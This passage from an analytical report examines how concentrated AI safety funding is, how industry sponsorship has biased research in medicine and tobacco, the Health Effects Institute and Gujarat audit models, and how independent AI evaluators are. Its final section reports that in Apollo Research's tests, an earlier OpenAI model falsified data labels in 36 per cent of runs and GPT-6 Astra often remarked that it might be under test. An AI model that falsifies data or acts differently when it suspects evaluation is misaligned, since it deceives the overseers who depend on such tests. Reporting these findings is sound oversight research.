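| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Its own funds | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
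| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | Various | 7 | 33 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient supplied about 72 per cent of the 2025 total, and H for the whole field was 0.54, equivalent to fewer than two equal funders. On the 2026 estimates, Coefficient's share falls to 54 per cent and H to 0.33, equivalent to about three equal funders, even though Coefficient more than doubled its giving.

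Much of that improvement depends on the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. Manifund bases its figure of $250 million on the Foundation's statement in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". That programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November the Foundation had not published a list of those grants. Without the $250 million, H for 2026 is 0.42.

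Some rows also share a donor. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round, nearly as much as Tallinn, and tentatively offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a newer fund with a similar method. Counting these sums with Coefficient's raises H for 2026 from 0.33 to 0.35. That calculation assumes all of Coefficient's money comes from one couple, which is no longer quite true. According to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), Coefficient directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all causes.

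Coefficient's AI safety grants are only part of its total giving, which passed $1 billion in 2025 and is heading for $2 billion in 2026. Much of that total goes to global health and farm animal welfare. Coefficient puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion for 2026, including $352 million in August 2026 alone. Manifund gets $409 million for 2025 by adding up two of Coefficient's funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly. On either figure, Coefficient supplied about 70% of AI safety funding that year. Some of these commitments cover several years, so grantees will receive part of the money later.

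The table does not include governments. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has pooled over £27 million for research, and an American defence and science programme called AI Forge offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year. These sums are small compared with Coefficient's, but governments also fund their own safety institutes. Public funding is not always separate from companies, since the Alignment Project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

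### What concentration means for one grantee

GiveWell, a charity that recommends other charities, lets its largest supporter, Coefficient and Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation), pay no more than 20 per cent of its operating expenses (GiveWell, 2017). If GiveWell held every supporter to that limit, its H could not exceed 0.2.

AI safety nonprofits could not all follow a rule that Coefficient may supply at most a fifth of their budgets. If Coefficient gives them $1 billion, they would need $4 billion from other sources, but the other funders on Manifund's list expect to give only about $850 million. A single nonprofit can reduce its dependence on Coefficient by persuading other donors to support it, but unless those donors give more overall, some other nonprofit becomes more dependent.

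FAR.AI's five-funder round is about as varied as any in the field. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It argues that varied funding will help FAR.AI withstand changes in funding conditions and offer researchers long-term jobs.

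FAR.AI's five supporters are not fully separate, because three of them, or the people behind them, helped finance the other two. CSET opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn among the AI Safety Fund's backers, alongside the AI companies. The lab's announcement doesn't give the amount from each funder, so readers can't tell whether FAR.AI's H is closer to 0.2 or 0.8.

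Long grants somewhat ease the pressure of relying on one donor. Epoch AI has a recommended renewal of $68 million over three years, more than twice what Coefficient gave it in the previous four. The renewal would make Epoch more dependent on Coefficient but give Coefficient less discretion over Epoch's funding during those three years. A nonprofit in this position is most exposed to donor pressure in the year before renewal, so that would be the time to look for softer language in its reports.

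### When a large donor disappears

AI safety nonprofits have already lost one big donor suddenly. In February 2022, the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the Future Fund and talked of giving away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. By September the fund had committed roughly $160 million, much of it to work on AI and other catastrophic risks. On 10 November its staff resigned together and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

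Some grantees had hired people or signed leases because they had been promised grants that would not be paid. Others had already received their grants, but FTX's creditors might want the money back. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team, said it would return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for many projects in the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money), agreed to repay about $26.8 million.

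Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply to it instead. This saved some projects, but it also left the field more reliant on its largest source of money after the second-largest collapsed. A funder that steps in during a crisis can choose whom to rescue when applicants have the fewest alternatives.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens and has written about the expected donations from AI shareholders, told Transformer that even if the AI boom collapsed, nobody would claw back gifts of honestly earned shares the way FTX's creditors clawed back its gifts. Grantees could keep what they had received, but they would lose the future gifts they were counting on, and FTX's collapse suggests that this could happen quickly.

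### The money on its way from AI companies

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated how much charitable money the AI boom would create. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, adds up three pools:

- The OpenAI Foundation owned 26 per cent of a company then worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged 80 per cent of their wealth. If they owned about 13 per cent of a $900 billion company, the pledge came to roughly $90 billion.
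- Anthropic's employees had perhaps $60 billion in accounts set aside for charity or due to go there, an estimate scaled up from an earlier one.

That makes $370 billion. If the owners gave away 10 per cent a year, they would give $37 billion, compared with about $600 billion a year for all charitable giving in the United States. Ransohoff chose 10 per cent because foundations pay out 5 to 9 per cent of their assets on average, and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants) pay out 20 to 25 per cent. If the two companies doubled in value and donors gave away 15 per cent, annual giving would approach $100 billion.

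Ransohoff calls this "napkin math", and both inputs could be badly wrong. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who studies philanthropy, says in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that the wealthy have tended to give about 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield around $4 billion to $6 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because Reich's rate seems to describe wealth in general, while Ransohoff's describes money already meant for charity. In the same discussion, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, accepts Ransohoff's estimate as an order of magnitude but says the range of outcomes is much wider than a single figure can show, because it depends on two volatile companies. The $37 billion would also be shared among all causes, so AI safety will have to compete for it with malaria nets, medical research and others.

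The value of the pledge by Anthropic's founders can change quickly. Transformer valued it at $37.8 billion in March 2026. In October it was worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private share price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), and in November it was worth $112 billion at the IPO price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Its value had roughly tripled in eight months, although the founders had promised nothing new, and it could fall as fast. Anthropic's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable.

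Anthropic has added two further sources of funding. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company matches employees' donations at up to three to one. It also plans to put at least 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026). At the flotation's valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5 per cent would be worth $75 billion. Little of this money has reached charities so far. Pollard notes that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

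The OpenAI Foundation has enormous assets but is only starting to give. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets, though it had held the stake in its present form for only two months. It has since sped up, approving $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paying out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. Berger expects the Foundation to eventually count as a private foundation under American tax law and have to pay out 5 per cent a year. On its 2025 assets, that would be more than $8 billion, at least four times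 what all the funders in the table expect to spend on AI safety in 2026.

If even a small part of this money goes to safety nonprofits, the field's H will probably fall and its ρ will rise. TNW argues that a fall in AI companies' shares would shrink the money for checking those companies just as it made the case for checking them stronger. The claim about funding seems right, and it gives a nonprofit whose donors got rich from AI a financial interest in the industry's success, even if no donor ever mentions it. The claim that the case for checking would be stronger is debatable, because a crash might slow the companies down and reduce the danger, or it might push them to cut safety staff and release models early.

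### Ties between funders and companies

Some of the field's established funders already had such an interest. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) among the others. The people or organisations behind four of the funders in the table had bought shares in one frontier lab. They may have sold or given away those shares since, but a donor who still held them would gain from Anthropic's success while paying for research on its risks.

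In October 2026, Coefficient said that by default neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies among their newer investments. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. The foundation seems a sensible recipient because it buys mosquito nets and has no part in judging AI companies.

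Personal ties between funders and AI companies are harder to give up than financial stakes. Holden Karnofsky co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and now works at Anthropic, which his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded. He led a revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. The version announced in February 2026 recommends that companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Transformer reports that Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

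This shows how a nonprofit could satisfy a rule about financial interests and still depend on the goodwill of the people it reviews, though it does not show that Karnofsky influences Coefficient's grants, which he no longer oversees. Some organisations, including Astralis and METR, address this by taking no money from major AI companies or their employees. But Transformer found in March 2026 that FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from frontier lab employees.

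Coefficient also funds commentary on this subject, as Transformer's main funder and a supporter of Asterisk. Both publications disclose this funding and have printed sharp criticism of the kind of philanthropy Coefficient does, which is some evidence that a dominant donor can fund grantees without interfering.

### Berger's defence

Berger's main argument is that organisations funded by concentrated philanthropy usually had no other source of money. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropic support. Government safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and he hopes regulators will one day hire people trained through philanthropy. In resource-dependence terms, a safety nonprofit that relies on Coefficient depends on one donor instead of on companies.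 That was probably a good exchange, since Redwood could examine OpenAI's worst incident without needing OpenAI's money.

He also denies that Coefficient is close to one company. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said, adding that Coefficient lacks the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He expects Coefficient's dominance to fade, and in the Asterisk discussion he guesses that new donors will defer to organisations like it for well under half of their money. This is partly because the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about half of that money, will make its own decisions. Coefficient has conceded that it holds "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

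Reich argues that large-scale philanthropy turns private wealth into public influence, and that such power deserves scrutiny more than gratitude. Berger sees it as personal giving on a larger scale, and thinks donors can help many people and solve problems that governments and markets neglect. Reich still recommends Coefficient to newly rich donors. He thinks they want to give effectively, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, and that giving through an established grantmaker is one of the few ways to do all three. If many of them take that advice, AI safety will get more money, but its funding will stay just as concentrated.

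### One large funder or several?

Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, argues that two funders the size of Coefficient would be better than one twice as large. He judges concentration by whether another funder could take over if a grantee's main funder left, and thinks that none could for many of Coefficient's grantees. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, without prompting from Coefficient, what it would think of an idea. This is consistent with Pfeffer and Salancik's account of dependence.

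He argues that a grantee's survival can depend on the judgement of a single programme officer, that a dominant funder's blind spots become the whole field's, and that a scandal at that funder would hurt everyone it supports. He also argues that no one organisation is likely to be good at judging both a $100,000 start-up grant and a $100 million expansion. The first worry is more pressing now that a typical Coefficient grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. This lets Coefficient move fast (it approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation), but it also means fewer people have to agree before a grantee gains or loses its main income.

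Lewars also doubts that one funder could spend the coming money. His rule of thumb is that a large grantmaker can at most double its giving in a year. Coefficient's total giving is growing at about that rate, although its AI safety commitments have nearly tripled. Lewars acknowledges that the advisory firm and small fund he runs could gain from a more varied market.

The most practical objection is that experienced grantmakers are scarce. Coefficient describes staff time as the main limit on its growth. Its staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that with one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. The funders on Manifund's list have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff for AI safety, 75 of them at Coefficient. A new foundation would probably have to hire from existing ones, as the OpenAI Foundation has done. It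 recruited Jacob Trefethen, who ran a health portfolio at Coefficient (Associated Press, 2026), and Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grants at Schmidt Sciences. New funders will probably also choose grants less well in their first years, and they can waste money, for instance when two of them unknowingly pay for the same project.

A subtler problem is the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them determines whether the action is taken. Suppose a project would do harm, for example by making dangerous AI capabilities easier to copy, and each funder has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that the project gets funded is 10 per cent with one funder, 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵) with five, and 79 per cent with fifteen.

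By the same arithmetic, having more funders helps worthwhile projects that many funders would reject. If each funder has a 50 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a worthwhile project, a single funder leaves half of such projects without money, while five funders deciding independently all reject only about 3 per cent. Research that embarrasses powerful companies may well be among the projects that many funders would reject. Whether more funders would do more good than harm depends on whether funding a harmful project is worse than rejecting a worthwhile one, and that varies with the work. The curse is a strong reason for caution about experiments that could spread dangerous methods, but a much weaker one for an audit or a critical report, where the worst result is usually a wasted grant.

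Lewars proposes having a handful of large funders, perhaps fewer than fifteen, who consult each other. They could warn each other about dangerous projects and avoid funding the same work twice. But the more closely funders consult, and the more often they hire each other's staff, the more their decisions will resemble those of a single funder. A nonprofit that Coefficient had turned down would then have little reason to expect a different answer from another funder. Funders could limit this by sharing facts about safety hazards and existing grants but keeping their verdicts private until each has decided.

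## Can research paid for by an industry stay free of it?

Much of the upcoming funding for AI safety will come from people who profit from AI. Medicine has the most evidence on how research turns out when the funder has a stake in the answer. Drug and device makers pay for six times as many clinical trials as the US federal government, according to *Cochrane in CORR®: Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Devji and Busse, 2017). Most trial reports also name their funders, so researchers can compare company-funded trials with the rest.

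### The sponsorship effect in medicine

The best-known comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), which Andreas Lundh and four colleagues wrote for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They combined 75 papers, each comparing company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials behind those papers at more than 8,000.

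Lundh's team reported risk ratios, which here mean the share of company-funded studies that favoured the product divided by the same share for other studies. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio was 1.27 for results on whether the treatment worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 for overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 per cent of other studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 per cent of company-funded ones did. The team rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers had usable data on side effects, too few to show whether the two groups differed.

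Poor technique doesn't explain the gap. Company-funded studies assigned patients to treatments and followed them up about as well as other studies did. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader who used the usual checklist would have missed the problem. Lisa Bero, one of the review's authors, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

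A sponsor can bias results without faking anything. TranspariMED (2017), summarising the review, mentions the framing of questions and the selective reporting of favourable results. Suppose a new painkiller helps 60 patients in 100, the best existing drug also helps 60, and an older drug helps 45. A company that tests its painkiller against the older drug will probably get a favourable result, and every number it publishes will be true. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with each other. About 90 per cent of the company-funded trials favoured the sponsor's drug, so which drug came out ahead depended largely on who had funded the trial.

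Selective reporting can make a useless drug look effective. If researchers give patients such a drug and measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking like a success by luck, the chance of at least one apparent success is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). A sponsor that controls the report can lead with that outcome. Devji and Busse say that publication agreements limiting academic authors' independence are common.

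Company-funded trials may also get better results because companies drop weak drugs early, so the ones they pay to test in large trials are better. Lundh's team blames bias, but a comparison of this kind can't fully rule out the alternative. In six papers, however, the conclusions of company-funded studies agreed with those studies' own results less often than in other research (risk ratio 0.83). Better drugs would improve the results, but they wouldn't explain why the conclusions matched those results less often.

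Studies don't always find a sponsorship effect. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts 11 earlier studies of surgery, of which five found an effect and six did not. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers 67 trials of additives to infant formula and reports no significant link between funding and conclusions. But 32 of the 40 company-funded trials in that sample (80 per cent) reached positive conclusions, compared with 7 of the 11 independently funded trials (64 per cent). The ratio is 1.26, close to what Lundh's team found across medicine. Eleven independently funded trials are too few to distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

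Newer data suggest that openness about methods may not be enough. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 per cent of the trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those that also had other funders. Favourable results had no clear link to whether the full protocol was available or whether only company analysts had handled the data. Mixed funding may have reduced industry's influence, or public funders may have joined trials whose outcomes were harder to predict.

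### How the tobacco industry used real science

By the end of 1953, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced the companies that supporting science and using it to create doubt would serve them better than avoiding it.

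The council gave grants to university scientists, and a board of scientific advisers screened the applications. Many grantees did respectable work on the basic biology of disease. That work could not settle whether cigarettes caused cancer, but while it went on, the companies could say the question was still open. In a survey that Michael Cummings and colleagues published in 1991, nearly all the council-funded scientists who replied agreed that smoking causes serious and often fatal diseases. The council could benefit from these scientists' research and reputations without changing their minds about smoking.

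In 1972 Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described the industry's strategy in a memo to the institute's president. He wrote of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" while encouraging objective research (memo reproduced by SourceWatch). The historian Brandt argues in *Inventing conflicts of interest* (2012) that the campaign depended on giving academics a conflict of interest.

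The council had experts review grant applications, which is one of the controls people usually ask for, but the companies could bypass it. Court findings quoted in SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects* describe a separate category of research that the scientific advisers did not screen. The top lawyers of six tobacco companies and outside law firms directed the process instead. They presumably had a reason to avoid the advisers, which suggests that the screening had some value where it applied.

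The council lacked other controls too. None of its funders had an interest in finding harm, and no one outside the industry made sure that it studied the question smokers most needed answered. It also combined research with public relations, issuing press releases and newsletters alongside its grants. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) treated the council as part of an enterprise through which the companies had denied and distorted the harms of smoking for decades.

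Outsiders had little chance of seeing this at the time. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first research on the industry's internal documents to 1995, some forty years after the council began. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts that a legal settlement dissolved the council in 1998 and that Kessler's verdict barred the companies from rebuilding it.

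### The Health Effects Institute

The American vehicle industry has paid for research on its own pollution under much stricter rules. In 1980, the industry and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, set up the Health Effects Institute to study how air pollution affects health. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, chaired the board for its first 21 years. The current sponsors include 19 vehicle and engine makers, according to the annual report of the Health Effects Institute (2025). The report does not list a sponsor as the employer of any board member.

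The institute has a firewall, meaning rules that keep those who pay for research from choosing, supervising or editing it. A description of an EPA grant on HigherGov, a website that tracks government awards, sets out the process:

1. The institute consults the EPA, the companies and others on a five-year research plan, then invites proposals on topics from it.
2. Outside scientists assess the proposals, and a Research Committee selects studies and oversees them.
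3. The board reviews the whole selection process before it approves the money.
4. A separate Review Committee examines each finished study and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
5. The institute publishes a report on every study it funds, together with the commentary.

Because the two committees are separate, the people who chose a study don't judge whether it succeeded. The publication rule prevents the most obvious form of selective reporting, since a sponsor can't withhold a study whose results it dislikes. Sponsors do have a say in which questions are studied, so the firewall protects that choice less well than it protects the results.

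The institute's hardest test came after 1997, when the EPA set limits on fine particles, which are specks of soot and other matter small enough to be breathed deep into the lungs. The EPA based the limits partly on the Harvard Six Cities study, which had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjustment for smoking and other factors, death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Industry groups and some lawmakers doubted the result and wanted to see the data, but the researchers had promised the participants privacy.

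Both sides could accept the institute as a referee. It chose a new team, led by Daniel Krewski, which got access to the confidential records, checked them for errors, repeated the original calculations and tried other statistical models. The new estimate was 28 per cent. The team also re-examined a larger study by the American Cancer Society and broadly confirmed it, but reported that sulphur dioxide, a gas, was also linked to deaths. The institute published the confirmation in 2000, even though vehicle makers, who helped fund it, would have gained if the original findings had been overturned.

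It has kept publishing results that some backers may dislike. Its supporters include the American Petroleum Institute and ExxonMobil, yet in December 2025 it released a study that identified oil and gas activity as the dominant source of air pollution around monitoring sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. These cases show that the firewall can hold under pressure, but not how much of the credit belongs to the rules, since nobody ran a similar institute without them.

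Its finances are weaker than its reputation. In the year to June 2025 it took in $13.3 million, 56 per cent of it from the EPA and 40 per cent from industry. EPA grants for the main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while EPA contracts for energy research more than doubled to $5.1 million. It spent $2.5 million more than it took in. Its net assets had fallen from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years, leaving enough to cover about four and a half months of spending, and donors had restricted how nearly two-thirds of that could be used.

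In September 2025 the EPA awarded the institute a further $15 million over five years. That averages $3 million a year, less than the programme received from the agency in 2024. The president had proposed halving the EPA's total 2026 budget, but the final law cut it by only 4 per cent, as Healthy Schools Network's *EPA’s School Environment Health Program Supported by Congress* reports. In November 2026 the institute was still advertising jobs and naming new fellows, according to Health Effects Institute's *HEI Energy Publishes Two Investigator Reports*.

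The EPA's money provides a check on industry influence as well as a larger budget. A regulator and the companies it regulates would usually want a pollution study to err in opposite directions, so each has reason to object if the other interferes. If the EPA withdrew, the institute could keep its committees and its publication rule but would lose that check.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Case histories can't show whether a good result came from the rules or from the people involved. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer, because it changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories and kept them the same for the others.

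Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

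Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
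- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors at those plants reported 7 per cent of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, but in the back-checks, 59 per cent were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29 per cent of cases.

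The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent but did not end them. Auditors' readings still clustered suspiciously just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly where the new rules stopped plants from choosing or paying them, so it is unlikely that the new system merely attracted more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of that figure, which drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1 per cent of readings. Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Accurate reports probably changed conduct mainly at the worst plants because the regulator treated those plants more harshly. It threatened closure or cut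 off power in more than 70 per cent of its actions against plants over ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of those against plants just above it.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, since plants would still choose whom to hire. There is weaker evidence on two individual parts. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, when the accuracy bonuses began. Under the old system, auditors who had recently had a surprise back-check at one plant reported more accurately at others.

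The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. Two years is also a short time, and auditors might eventually have colluded with the colleges that checked their work.

### Which parts of a firewall have evidence behind them?

The strongest evidence comes from the experiment, which supports barring the organisation under examination from choosing or paying the researcher, provided that someone also checks the work. The evidence for other common rules is weaker because it comes from case histories or from comparisons with more than one possible explanation.

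| Rule | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor doesn't choose who does the work | Gujarat | No test apart from the other reforms |
| Pay is fixed and comes from a common pool | Gujarat | No test apart from the other reforms |
| An independent team repeats some of the work | Gujarat, with some separate evidence | Needs something a second team can measure |
| Accurate work earns more | Readings rose when bonuses began | Timing was not random |
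| Separate committees select and review studies | Health Effects Institute | One institute, with no comparison |
| Every study gets published | Health Effects Institute | No direct test of the rule |
| Funders have opposing interests | Health Effects Institute; trials with mixed funding | Either side can leave |
| Funding and methods are public | Little sign that it reduces bias in drug trials | Readers may not know how far to discount a result |

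Disclosure is still useful, because without it nobody could have measured the sponsorship effect. It lets readers be sceptical, but it doesn't remove the sponsor's influence on the research.

Some of these rules would be harder to apply to AI than to factories. An engineering college could check whether an auditor had told the truth by measuring the same chimney again with the same equipment. A second team can repeat a test of an unreleased AI model only if the company gives it access, and there may be no measurement to check a forecast of catastrophe against. Paying evaluators from a common fund and having an outside party assign them don't require such a measurement, but AI companies mostly still choose their own outside evaluators.

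The evidence is weakest on who should choose the research questions. The Gujarat experiment could not test this because the regulator had already decided which pollutants to measure. The tobacco council's history suggests that a sponsor can gain most from honest researchers by influencing which questions they study. A safety nonprofit that takes industry money could at least publish the questions its staff and outside critics ranked highest, alongside those it funded.

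## How independent are the outside evaluators of AI companies?

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies can still depend on them. It needs early access to models, computing credits, information from inside the company and permission to publish, and a company can withhold any of these. METR refuses AI companies' money, but its trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon could not have gone ahead without those companies' help.

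### What a company can withhold

A company seldom has to refuse evaluators access, because granting it late has much the same effect. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of test runs, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but 41 to 51 per cent of Astra's samples contained a remark that it might be in a test. Although OpenAI could truthfully say that an outside group had tested the model, Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* concludes that the low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, partly because the evaluators had so little time.

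Many evaluators get less access than this. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, independent auditors typically have only the public access any customer has, and companies rarely let them examine training data or code. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the amount of access shapes an evaluator's whole method. An evaluator with only public access can measure what a model does, for example, but can't check whether the company's own monitoring would catch it.

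Computing credits matter because evaluators now use AI models to do much of the analysis. OpenAI gave credits to the METR and Redwood staff who investigated it in 2026, and they used about $400,000 worth in six days. During the investigation, OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It could have slowed the investigation without refusing anything, because some of the work could have taken up to ten times as long at the original limit.

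Companies that let evaluators publish their findings usually also require them to keep some information secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and the use of animal codenames for unreleased models. Companies would probably share much less without such rules. Under the same rules, METR's staff may not comment on a lab based on private information, and outside official statements they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no lab is close to a certain capability. They should also avoid confirming that METR lacks access to something, since people could work out from this what it does have. A company that refuses to share a model can therefore expect METR's staff not to mention the refusal in conversation.

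### Payment, credits and review

The evaluators disagree most about payment. METR refuses payment, while Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo argues that evaluation should become an established industry whose workers earn fair pay. Under its published rules, Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. Apollo's clients still choose and pay their own evaluator, whereas factories under the new rules in Gujarat did not choose or pay their auditors.

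Apollo's client list is also short. *A Science of Scheming* lists 18 assessments that Apollo contributed to companies' system cards (the safety documents that companies publish with new models) between August 2024 and October 2026. Thirteen were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic, and one each for Google DeepMind and Meta. The concentration index H for these counts is 0.56, equivalent to fewer than two equal clients. The counts don't show how much each client paid, but they suggest that losing OpenAI as a client would be hard for Apollo.

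Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so it can evidently still say no to a lab. A newer difficulty is that Apollo, which became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, is building tools for monitoring AI agents. Apollo Research (2026) says it will prioritize companies at the frontier of building or using such agents. Its published conflict-of-interest rules, which predate its change in legal status, cover grants and investments but don't mention product sales. If a frontier lab bought the tools, Apollo could have the kind of side business that the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter rules out for evaluators placed inside a lab.

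Redwood Research gets most of its funding from philanthropic grants, and it took no payment from OpenAI for the 2026 investigation. It also advises companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, on managing AI agents that may not follow instructions, according to Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*. Epoch AI sells some of its work to AI companies, but it does not lobby or take positions on AI policy, so clients have one less reason to try to influence it.

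Even evaluators that refuse fees accept free credits. This is easier to defend than taking cash, because credits can't be used to pay salaries. But METR uses free credits for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so much of its work would become more expensive if a company stopped supplying them.

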